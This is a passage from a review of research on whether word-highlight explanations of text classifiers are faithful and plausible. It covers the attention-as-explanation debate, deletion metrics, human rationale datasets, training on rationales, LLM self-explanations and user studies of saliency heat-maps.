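Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that if the answer stays the same after the highlighted words are removed, the explanation may be unfaithful, since those words may not have been the real basis for the answer. But redundancy in the text also leaves the answer unchanged, and the comprehensiveness score can't distinguish the two cases. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that altered or synthetic inputs may contain patterns a language model can exploit, such as signs that a language model wrote the text. The test might then measure the model's response to those patterns.

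Measures of faithfulness also need to be checked. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests whether existing measures can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, using pairs created by editing language models. On four tasks, including fact-checking and counting objects, every measure often failed to beat a random baseline. The explanations were written sentences rather than highlights, so the result doesn't transfer directly to comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

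Basu and Chakraborty ran a small check on highlights, using four cases in which a gradient method had picked "a" over adjectives such as "gorgeous". Deletion and replacement both gave these highlights a win rate of zero, which is correct if the model relied on the adjectives. That assumption rests on plausibility, and it would be false for a classifier like the Larkin one.

### The attention dispute

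Months before ERASER appeared, three papers debated whether attention weights explain predictions. Many researchers had been displaying the weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if the weights explain predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace tested mainly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradient scores averaged about 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores, which record the change in output after deleting each word, was about 0.3. For a simpler network that handles each word separately before averaging, the correlation between attention and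 gradient scores rose to about 0.65. This fits their suspicion that the correlations are weak because recurrent networks mix information between words before assigning attention weights.

Then they changed the weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for very different weights that would give nearly the same output, and found them. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitute weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. There were exceptions, such as the task of detecting diabetes in hospital records. A few words strongly indicated the disease, and altering the weights for patients predicted to have it did change the prediction.

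Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They examined only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the items entering the attention layer, regardless of how earlier layers had processed the words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the label changed. Removing the item with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But for their main type of network, neither removal changed the label in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset. They think this is partly because texts are redundant, since a question about sport may signal its topic in several sentences.

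Removing items one after another in order of their gradients usually changed the label sooner than removing them in order of their attention weights. In every network that mixed information between words, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order. In networks without such mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

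In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but criticized the experiments that used substitute weights. A network learns the components that compute its attention weights together with the rest of its parameters. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that finding another explanation doesn't make the original one false.

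They proposed four tests:

- **Equal weights.** They forced the network to weight every position equally. On two news datasets it performed almost as well as before, so attention was doing too little there for the dispute to matter.
- **Random starts.** They trained the same network eight times from different starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For some diabetes records they varied a lot, which made Jain and Wallace's substitutes look less remarkable.
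- **Transfer to a simpler model.** They gave the weights to a model that processes each word without its neighbours. On IMDB it scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal ones (on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1).
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second network to copy the first one's predictions while using different weights. It succeeded, though its weights usually could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's had without costing accuracy in the copying.

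The simpler model performed poorly with the adversary's weights, scoring only 0.700 on IMDB. Attention weights therefore carry information about which words are useful for the task, and a heat-map of them isn't arbitrary. But the adversary also confirmed that quite different weights can produce the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that anyone looking to attention for the one faithful explanation should be wary.

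Later work qualified the adversary result in opposite directions. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that making the second network copy the first one's mistakes severely limits the alternatives it can find, which would understate how replaceable the weights are. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different weights on question answering and sentence inference. Jain and Wallace's weak correlations and Serrano and Smith's removal results largely held up. They justify rejecting attention as a default explanation for recurrent text classifiers, but don't show that it is always wrong.

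### Select-then-predict models

Jain and Wallace then worked with Wiegreffe and Pinter to design FRESH, the select-then-predict method they published in 2020. A select-then-predict model passes only the highlighted words to the part that makes the prediction, instead of testing afterwards whether those words mattered.

The approach goes back to Lei and colleagues, who trained a selector and a predictor together without showing them any human-marked rationales. Training minimised a cost with three parts:

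cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

The second term keeps the rationale short, the third favours unbroken phrases, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each. Lei and colleagues trained the system on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. When it predicted the appearance rating, 96 per cent of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81 per cent for an attention model that selected a similar share of the text. This shows that the selector found the relevant passages, but it doesn't test faithfulness, which the design was supposed to ensure.

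Joint training is difficult because the selector either includes a word or leaves it out, so it can't improve by making small adjustments to its choice. Lei and colleagues had to sample many selections and learn from the average. When Jain and colleagues retrained this kind of model on film-review sentences with five random starting points, its F1 score ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 in one configuration. Errors in one part can also cause errors in the other. *FR* (2022) describes how the predictor can overfit uninformative words that the selector passes on. In its design, the two parts share a component that also processes the full text.

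FRESH trains the classifier that scores the words separately from the one that makes the final prediction. Even attention weights can be used as scores. They needn't be faithful to the first classifier, because FRESH guarantees faithfulness only for the final classifier, which receives only the selected words.

The loss of accuracy varied by task. Given 30 per cent of each film review, the best version of FRESH had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a model given the full review. On single sentences from film reviews, which have fewer words to spare, using only 20 per cent of each sentence lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.81.

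DeYoung and colleagues regard such models as faithful by construction and don't compute deletion scores for them. But the guarantee doesn't cover how the model chooses the words, and Trojan explanations exploit this gap. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) applies a related idea to large language models by restricting which concepts in the input can influence the decision. It still measures the result, partly by comparing each concept's effect on the answer with how often the explanation cites it as an influence.

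Jain and colleagues also tested whether people could replace the last classifier. They used 100 film reviews and 100 reading-comprehension items, in which the task is to judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is true. Three crowdworkers saw each highlight without the rest of the text, chose a label, and rated their confidence and how easy the highlight was to read. Each highlight was either one continuous block or a set of scattered words.

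| Source of the highlight | Format | Film reviews: correct | Film reviews: readability (1–5) | Comprehension: correct | Comprehension: readability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | As marked | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
| FRESH | Block | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| FRESH | Scattered | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |
| Random | Block | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| Random | Scattered | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |

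People could usually classify film reviews from FRESH's highlights, and on both tasks they found continuous blocks easier to read than scattered words. Their accuracy on the film reviews is less impressive given that they also labelled 84 per cent correctly from random blocks. The reviews averaged 728 words, so a 30 per cent highlight contained more than 200 words, and almost any passage that long reveals the reviewer's opinion. On reading comprehension, people's accuracy was only four percentage points higher with FRESH's blocks than with random ones, and they were slightly more confident with the random blocks.

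## Human-annotated rationales as a benchmark and a training target

Researchers can score a rationale by comparing it with the words that people marked as the reason for the correct label, without having to rerun the model. This comparison measures plausibility, but as DeYoung and colleagues point out, agreement with people doesn't establish that the model relied on the highlighted words.

### How people mark rationales

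By 2007, Zaidan and colleagues were collecting rationales for text classification and using them to train classifiers. The training penalised a classifier for disagreeing with the words annotators had marked. They also made "contrast examples", which were copies of a text without the marked words. DeYoung and colleagues later built the comprehensiveness score on this idea. A collection of 2,000 film reviews from this line of work is still in use.

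Annotators' instructions affect what counts as a good highlight. Nobody asked the film-review annotators to find all the evidence, and they marked only about 11 per cent of the words, so a model that highlights another equally good phrase loses credit for it. For the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the evidence in part of the film-review collection. In e-SNLI, another ERASER dataset, the rules depended on the label. Annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other, but could mark words only in the second if the two were merely compatible.

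The table shows how well annotators agreed on six of ERASER's seven datasets. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Task | Average length (tokens) | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Label a review positive or negative | 774 | 0.71 |
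| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Judge whether an answer about a passage is true | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice common-sense question | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Decide how one sentence bears on another | 16 | 0.74 |

Some of these figures overstate agreement. For film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents, which members of their team annotated. The seventh dataset has no agreement figure because doctors marked evidence in clinical trial reports, but no second doctor repeated the work.

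The usual "human rationales" for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a widely used set of short film-review extracts, are derived from people's sentiment ratings of every phrase in each extract, not from people marking reasons. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, turned those ratings into highlights with a rule that keeps a phrase if its sentiment is stronger than that of any of its parts. Later studies, including UNIREX, used these highlights as human rationales.

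HateXplain, which Mathew and colleagues released in 2021, was the first hate speech benchmark with rationales at the level of single words. It contains about 20,000 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech, and posts labelled normal have no rationale. Agreement was 0.42 on the labels and 0.49 on the rationales, according to Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*. (These figures use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.)

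### Scoring the overlap

Suppose an annotator marks "acting is superb" in the review "Another Larkin film. The acting is superb". Precision is the share of the model's highlighted words that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's words that the model highlighted. Token F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A highlight on "superb" alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.50. A highlight on "The acting is superb" has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.86. A highlight on "Larkin" has an F1 of 0.

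Another measure compares whole spans by dividing the number of words the two highlights share by the number that appear in either. This gives 1/3 for "superb" and 3/4 for "The acting is superb". DeYoung and colleagues count a span as a match if the result exceeds 0.5, then calculate an F1 score from the matches. "Superb" therefore gets no credit, although another annotator might well have marked only that word.

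Both measures need a definite set of highlighted words. For methods that score every word, researchers use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). They lower the cut-off for highlighting step by step, record precision and recall each time, and measure the area under the resulting curve. Suppose a method scores "Larkin" highest, followed by "superb", "acting", "film" and "is". The annotator's words rank second, third and fifth, where precision is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/5. The average of these, a common estimate of the area, is 0.59.

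If the method had ranked "Larkin" last instead of first, it would have scored 0.92. That ranking would be misleading for a classifier that relies mainly on the director's name, yet it gets a much better score.

AUPRC also depends on the share of words people marked, which is roughly what a random ranking scores in a long text. A score of 0.3 is therefore better than random if people marked a tenth of the text, but worse if they marked half.

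### Deletion tests on human-annotated rationales

If human rationales are to serve as a reference for model explanations, it matters whether models use the words that people mark. Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets by applying the two deletion scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, to human rationales. They reversed sufficiency so that 1 is best and 0 is worst for both scores. Their models were two older classifiers (logistic regression and random forests), a recurrent network and RoBERTa.

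Human rationales often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, the most accurate model, their comprehensiveness was only between 0.3 and 0.5, and in five of the six datasets their sufficiency was lower than with logistic regression or random forests. A more accurate model therefore doesn't necessarily rely more on the words that people mark.

Some of the failures came from the annotators. For one item, the task was to decide whether a text supports the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the release date but not the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In an online comment with two personal attacks, an annotator marked only one, and deleting it made almost no difference because the other remained.

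In other cases, the human annotations were correct. In one pair of sentences, a man "sits" on a couch in one and is "laying down" on it in the other. The annotator marked the two verbs, which fully explain the contradiction. The model's prediction depended on those words (comprehensiveness was 0.999), but they weren't enough to produce it on their own (sufficiency was 0.002). Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned that the two verbs conflict.

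Annotators were looking for personal attacks, so they marked nothing in harmless comments. These empty rationales still had a sufficiency of 0.971 because the model predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with the model's output for an empty text, as Basu and Chakraborty later did. After the correction, rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty text. In FEVER, removing the evidence had affected "refutes" predictions more than "supports" predictions. The correction evened out this difference, which apparently reflected the model's default answer more than the quality of the evidence.

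Lower confidence didn't always mean more mistakes. On MultiRC, human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85, yet RoBERTa was more accurate with the rationale alone than with the whole passage. On e-SNLI, sufficiency was 0.77 and accuracy fell considerably. Retraining RoBERTa on rationales alone improved its accuracy on them in four of the six datasets, so some of the original losses came from the unfamiliar form of the input.

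Carton and colleagues also deleted random words from the human rationales. In the film reviews, the rationales stayed sufficient even after many deletions, which suggests that people had marked several phrases that each supported the label. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, sufficiency fell quickly, while the remaining text regained little of the lost evidence. We would expect this if the marked words work only in combination, and MultiRC's questions are designed to require several sentences.

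A low deletion score for a human rationale can therefore mean that the annotator missed something or that the model uses different evidence.

### When annotators disagree

For hate speech, there often isn't a single human rationale to match. Muscato and colleagues measured the overlap between annotators' highlights by dividing the number of words in both by the number in either. The overlap was only 0.35 for HateXplain, compared with 0.67 for a Portuguese dataset in which two experts had annotated comments about Brazilian politicians.

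The usual solution is a majority vote on each word, but this can discard the reason for a minority label. For one post about immigration and liberals, two annotators chose "hate speech" and marked words such as "immigration" and "islamic". The third chose "offensive" and also marked "idiot". A majority vote drops "idiot", even though that word may be why the third annotator chose the milder label.

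Muscato and colleagues instead weighted each word by how many annotators had marked it, then trained BERT classifiers to match their attention weights to the annotators' choices. On HateXplain, the best classifier trained this way had a token F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.65 for one trained on majority votes. On the Portuguese data, the majority-vote classifier did better, with 0.75 compared with 0.66. Muscato and colleagues conclude that graded rationales generally improve results, but these overlap scores suggest a narrower benefit, limited to data where disagreement is common. Each result comes from a single random seed.

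Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, combined HateXplain's annotations in two other ways, keeping either every word that any annotator marked or only the words that all of them marked. The larger set was more sufficient for all four of their models and usually more useful in training. Some of the gain in sufficiency is automatic, since keeping more of a post tends to preserve more of its evidence. The gain in training is better support for the view that disputed words are informative.

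Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to rate highlights on 40 HateXplain posts. The raters saw the post, the classifier's label and the highlighted words, and scored each highlight from 1 to 5 for plausibility, faithfulness and how much it clarified the decision. For faithfulness, they were told to consider whether the words reflected what had probably influenced the model, and whether removing them would probably change the prediction.

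The raters couldn't rerun the classifier without those words, so they could only guess, and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgments of faithfulness applies here. On one post, four of the five raters gave the highest score for faithfulness. Their agreement shows that they had similar expectations of the classifier, but they could all have been wrong. On a second post, about girls joining the Boy Scouts, average ratings for both plausibility and faithfulness were lower. That would be expected if people were judging much the same thing twice, though two posts are too few to establish it.

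The ratings could still be useful as predictions of whether deleting the highlighted words changes the label. Researchers could delete the words and check how often the raters were right. The raters' accuracy would measure how well people understand the classifier, while the deletions would provide the evidence about faithfulness.

### Rationales as extra training data

Human rationales might teach a model what to look for, even if they don't describe what it does. The largest test of this idea, *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025), used 128,649 pathology reports from cancer registries in three American states. The task was to identify which of 69 sites in the body the cancer had started in.

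The rationales came from routine quality control. Specialists reviewed about a tenth of the reports that an automatic system had coded. If they disagreed with its first choice, they entered the correct site and highlighted the supporting text. This produced 99,125 rationales, averaging about 14 words, or 4 per cent of a report. The rationales may therefore overrepresent reports that are difficult for machines.

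Metzner and colleagues trained two versions of a language model for medical text and tested them on 22,012 full reports. The F1 scores in the table weight all 69 cancer sites equally, so rare cancers affect them much more than they affect accuracy.

| Training data | Basic version: accuracy | Basic version: F1 | Extended version: accuracy | Extended version: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
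| Reports and 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Reports and 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |
| Reports with the rationale removed | 0.881 | 0.553 | 0.900 | 0.579 |
| Rationales only | 0.801 | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.426 |

Metzner and colleagues found that adding rationales improved accuracy a little, but adding the same number of new reports improved it more. They therefore recommend labeling more reports to improve accuracy. However, adding a rationale may take less effort than labeling a new report, because a specialist who has already read a report to label it can mark a phrase quickly. Metzner and colleagues agree that collecting labels and rationales together makes the best use of annotators' time.

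Removing the experts' chosen words from the training reports hardly changed accuracy. The words were good reasons for the diagnosis, but the models could learn nearly as well from the other 96 per cent of the text, perhaps because reports mention the cancer site more than once. F1 fell slightly more than accuracy, so the marked words may matter most for rare cancers. Models trained on rationales alone did poorly, but they learned from fragments of a few words and were then tested on full reports, so the change in format could explain much of the loss.

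Metzner and colleagues also measured how often the extended version's highest attention weights fell on words experts had marked. Training on reports and rationales together produced the most overlap, and training on rationales alone the least. Adding more reports gave similar results for attention to single words but not to phrases. By this measure, the rationales made the model's heat-maps somewhat more plausible, but attention weights are weak evidence about what the model used.

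Metzner and colleagues tested whether keeping only the rationales with good sufficiency scores would improve training. They tried two cut-offs and got inconsistent results. With the stricter cut-off, F1 rose from 0.571 to 0.580 for the basic version and fell from 0.617 to 0.610 for the extended version.

Kamp and colleagues studied this question on 14 tasks drawn from six datasets. They trained four small language models with an added penalty when attention weights departed from the human rationale. The penalty improved the average result on six to eight of the tasks, depending on the model. The clearest gain was in recognising arguments about topics that hadn't appeared in training, where BERT's F1 score rose by 14 per cent, compared with 1 per cent on familiar topics.

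Sufficiency didn't predict where training on rationales would help. The expected relationship appeared only for BERT, with a correlation of −0.49 across six datasets, and it wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.33). For individual texts the relationship sometimes reversed, with models often more accurate on texts whose rationales were least sufficient. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the sufficiency score mostly measures how the rest of the text affects the prediction, and propose calling it "contextual impact". An excellent human rationale can score badly if the classifier relies on a shortcut elsewhere in the text.

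### Training models to highlight what people would

Other researchers train models to produce human-like highlights. The effect on faithfulness depends on whether training changes only the highlighter or also what the classifier relies on. If the highlighter learns to mark "superb" while the classifier still relies on the name "Larkin", the highlight hides that reliance. If training instead makes the classifier rely on "superb", the same highlight is faithful, and the classifier is less likely to misjudge Larkin's next bad film.

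UNIREX, which Chan and colleagues developed, can do either. It minimises a combined cost:

cost = label error + α₁ × unfaithfulness + α₂ × difference from human rationales

The constants α₁ and α₂ weight the last two terms. The unfaithfulness term uses sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In the version with separate networks for highlighting and classifying, the highlighter learns only from the human rationales. The unfaithfulness term trains the classifier to depend on whatever words the highlighter selects.

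Chan and colleagues tested several versions on five datasets. Among the methods that learned from human rationales, the version trained for plausibility without the unfaithfulness term produced the most plausible but least faithful highlights. On film-review sentences, its comprehensiveness was 0.142, and adding the unfaithfulness term raised this to 0.319. Accuracy fell only from 94.9 to 93.8 per cent, and the highlights still matched the human rationales closely, with an AUPRC of 0.86. Human-like highlights can therefore also do well on deletion tests, at least in a system trained on them.

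In another experiment, they replaced the highlighter with fixed highlights and trained the classifier to depend on them. Comprehensiveness was 0.232 when the highlights were the words that people had marked and 0.242 when they came from the unmarked words, with nearly the same accuracy. Sufficiency was worse for the unmarked words, and the results varied between runs. Even so, good accuracy and a fair comprehensiveness score don't show that a classifier uses sensible evidence.

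Chan and colleagues also ran a small user study, because human rationales explain the correct label while a model may output the wrong one. Five people saw 50 film-review sentences with highlights and guessed which of two labels each model had given. One model, A2R+P, was a select-then-predict model trained on human rationales. Its highlights overlapped well with the human ones, but people guessed its label correctly only 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Yet they were more confident about A2R+P than about the other three systems, averaging 2.83 out of 4. When they saw its actual labels, they rated its highlights the worst fit to the prediction.

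Readers guessed A2R+P's predictions badly because the model often got the label wrong while highlighting words that supported the right one. The study doesn't show that the highlights caused the bad guesses. Readers who saw no highlights identified the correct label 92 per cent of the time, so they would probably have guessed A2R+P's predictions badly too. But the highlights gave readers no sign that the model was wrong. They also overlapped heavily with human rationales, yet people found them a poor explanation of the model's decision, so high overlap doesn't guarantee plausibility in the full sense.

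*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* takes the other approach and trains only the classifier. Its cost function is

cost = *w*₁ × label error on full texts + *w*₂ × rationale error, with *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1.

The second term rewards the classifier for giving the correct label a high score when it sees only the human rationale, and a low score when it sees only random words from the same text. For each combination of model and dataset, the study trained about 30 classifiers with different weights. It then explained their predictions with an existing attribution method, usually LIME, that was not trained on the human rationales.

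The gains in plausibility were mostly small. On HateXplain, the chosen version of DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, gained 1.1 percentage points of AUPRC and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies gained 7.0 points of AUPRC but lost 9.4 points of accuracy. On film reviews, plausibility rose by less than one point for all three classifiers. DistilBERT's gain of 0.5 points was a relative increase of 4.4 per cent, which implies a starting AUPRC of about 11 per cent. People marked about 11 per cent of the words in these reviews, so LIME's ranking probably matched their choices little better than a random one would. The study chose its preferred classifiers using test results, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

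Sufficiency usually improved, in one case by 0.40, while comprehensiveness usually fell slightly. The gain in sufficiency is weak evidence of faithfulness because these classifiers had been trained on shortened texts.

The study defends the pursuit of plausibility against Jacovi and Goldberg's ethical objection that training for plausibility teaches a system to persuade. It argues that the explanation method isn't trained and so can't learn to persuade, and that if the highlights look more sensible, the classifier has changed what it relies on. The study also cites Zhou and colleagues (2022), who argue that if two explanation methods are equally correct, the one closer to human reasoning may be preferable because people understand it better.

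This is a good answer if the attribution method is faithful, which the study's training setup assumes. If LIME misses the remaining influence of "Larkin", a classifier that still partly relies on the name may appear not to use it at all. The defence also doesn't cover systems that train the highlighter by itself, such as the plausibility-only version of UNIREX.

The study included no user test of its highlights, on the grounds that people would only repeat the judgments already in the annotations. A2R+P is a counterexample. Its highlights matched the annotations well, but people still rated them poorly once they saw the labels.

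### Self-explanations compared with human rationales

Large language models can quote the words behind an answer without training on human rationales. Brandl and Eberle compared these self-explanations with human rationales in three tasks: judging the sentiment of film-review sentences, finding signs of forced labour in news articles, and checking claims about climate change against statements from Wikipedia. They used four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families. These models are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

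The human rationales were collected in different ways. For one set of sentiment sentences, about eight crowdworkers per sentence chose a label and marked the words that supported it. Two annotators split the news articles, and most articles had only one annotator. For the climate claims, Brandl and Eberle first tried crowdsourcing, but the annotators had trouble with the software and the instructions, so two students and one of the researchers did the work instead. The three agreed only moderately (κ = 0.36), partly because some claims were vague. For example, "The polar bear population has been growing" doesn't specify a place or a period.

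The table shows how well the models' quotations agreed with the human rationales. Brandl and Eberle asked a model for a quotation only after it had answered correctly, except on the climate claims, where models marked the evidence before judging the claim as a whole.

| Task | Average length (tokens) | Agreement with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, English | 21 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21–0.48 |
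| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 945 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |

(The length for forced labour is the average for the whole collection of articles.)

Self-explanations were most plausible where a few obvious words decided the answer. Sentiment sentences have words like "funny" and "dull", and articles about overtime mention hours and days. Articles about abuse of vulnerability have no such obvious words, and the evidence can be spread across a long text. The low scores on climate claims are better than they look, because the human annotators didn't agree closely with each other either. Gemma 3's score of 0.24 was about two-thirds of their level of agreement.

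Attribution scores appear to have been the least plausible, although the evidence is descriptive. Brandl and Eberle examined the 5 per cent of words that each source of rationales ranked highest in the news articles. The human choices tended to form a narrative, with phrases about victims, children and factories. The models quoted more facts, such as numbers, places and procedures. The attribution method often picked out "Reuters", "CNN", reporters' names and pieces of web addresses.

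To compare faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked words step by step and plotted how far the model's preference for its correct answer fell. They did this for sentiment and forced labour but not for the climate claims. Masking the first 5 to 10 per cent of words had the greatest effect when the words came from self-explanations, followed by human rationales. Masking words chosen by attribution scores generally had less effect, though the better of the two attribution methods produced fast drops in some models.

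The order of masking favoured the human rationales and self-explanations over the attribution methods. People and models had supplied words without ranking them, so Brandl and Eberle tested the words on the model and masked the most influential ones first. Attribution methods had to rely on their own rankings. When the words from the self-explanations were masked in random order, the effect was much weaker. The self-explanations therefore usually contained influential words, but a user who sees ten highlighted words can't tell which of them mattered.

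In the news articles, the model's preference sometimes recovered as masking continued. Brandl and Eberle suggest that removing one influential phrase can change the meaning of other evidence. Human rationales produced a weaker form of the same pattern.

By contrast, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), cited by Kamp and colleagues, found that attribution scores were more faithful than self-explanations and agreed better with human rationales. The difference in masking order could explain some of the conflict over faithfulness, as could the choice of models and attribution methods.

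## Experiments on what readers infer from highlighted words

Annotators pick the words they think justify a label, whereas readers of a highlight have to infer from the chosen words what the model did. Even a faithful highlight is of little use if people misread it. Researchers have tested how people interpret highlights mainly by asking them how important a word was to a model, or what the model would output.

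### Rating the importance of one word

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people read a heat-map. Participants saw a short sentence from an online review with each word shaded in red, with deeper red for words that mattered more to a sentiment model. They then rated from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model. Fifty crowdworkers each rated one word in each of 150 sentences, which gave 7,500 ratings.

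Schuff and colleagues generated the colours at random, separately for each participant and without a model, so a word's colour was unrelated to its meaning or length. If people had rated the words by colour alone, no other property of a word would have affected its rating.

Colour had by far the largest effect on how important people rated a word, so they did use the highlights. But ratings also rose with the length of the word, up to about eight letters, and then fell. Schuff and colleagues think the rise is partly because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Ratings rose slowly during the session and were still rising at the 150th sentence. People also compared the colours within a sentence, so a word in the same shade looked more important when the other words were paler.

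Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. A third study, with 60 people, used English reviews again but computed the colours with integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual text.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) replicated the experiment with 150 Wikipedia sentences and again described the model as a fact-checker. In this study, 64 people saw random colours, and another 36 saw scores that SHAP, a widely used attribution method, had computed for a real language model. The table shows which factors besides colour itself had a statistically significant effect on ratings of ordinary heat-maps.

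| Factor | Reviews, random colours | German, random colours | Reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random colours | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position in the session | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
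| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Positive or negative sentiment | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested | Not tested |

Word length was the only factor that mattered in every study. Each study tested so many factors that one or two of the effects found in only some studies could be due to chance. Others may reflect the language or the task. For example, German capitalises every noun, so capital letters were much more common in the German study.

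### Whether readers substitute their own judgment

The sentiment row is the most relevant to plausibility. In the first study, people rated strongly positive or negative words as more important to a sentiment model than their colours indicated, as we would expect if people judge a model's reasons by their own. Ratings were lowest for mildly positive words and rose towards both extremes. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to judge which words mattered to the model, so they answered the easier question of which words would matter to themselves.

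Some of the participants' comments fit this. One person gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. A reader who judged words the same way would underrate "Larkin" in a heat-map that correctly showed it in deep red, and overrate a pale "superb".

This is weak evidence, though. The effect of sentiment was tiny compared with that of colour, and it wasn't significant in the study with integrated gradients. That study had only 3,000 ratings of ordinary heat-maps, because participants spent two-thirds of their time on alternative displays. Real attribution scores may also be higher for emotional words, which would make it harder to separate the effects of sentiment and colour.

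The doubters may also have been right. They were asked what they thought had mattered to the model, and the colours were in fact meaningless. But participants could not have known that, and the same scepticism would have misled them about a model that did depend on punctuation.

### Bar charts, adjusted colours and neighbouring words

The alternative displays were meant to correct the misreadings. One showed each word's score in a bar next to the word, with all bars the same width. This removed the effect of word length, which is consistent with the size of the coloured area having caused it.

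In the other, Schuff and colleagues used the results of their first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the colours paler or deeper to compensate. With these colours, ratings no longer drifted over the session, but the drift hadn't been significant with ordinary heat-maps in this study either. The adjusted colours also produced a new distortion by word length, as large as the old one. Neither display removed most of the other distortions.

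Jacovi and colleagues' replication found that the words on either side of a highlighted word also led readers to misjudge its importance. The effect depended on whether the neighbour formed a phrase with the rated word, as "New" does before "York", or didn't, like "since" after it. With random colours, ratings shifted towards the colour of the left-hand word in a phrase, so a deep red "New" made a moderately red "York" seem more important. A darker neighbour outside the phrase made the word seem less important.

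With SHAP scores, only right-hand neighbours within a phrase had a significant effect, and its direction depended on the colour of the rated word. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the results differ because SHAP scores for adjacent words are related, while random colours aren't. Neighbouring words can change how people read a highlight, but these two experiments don't establish when or in which direction.

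### Guessing a model's answers

Rating a coloured word is an artificial task. In a forward prediction test, people use the highlights to guess the model's output. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argued in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that such tests can mislead because of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument or explanation by whether it fits what one already believes.

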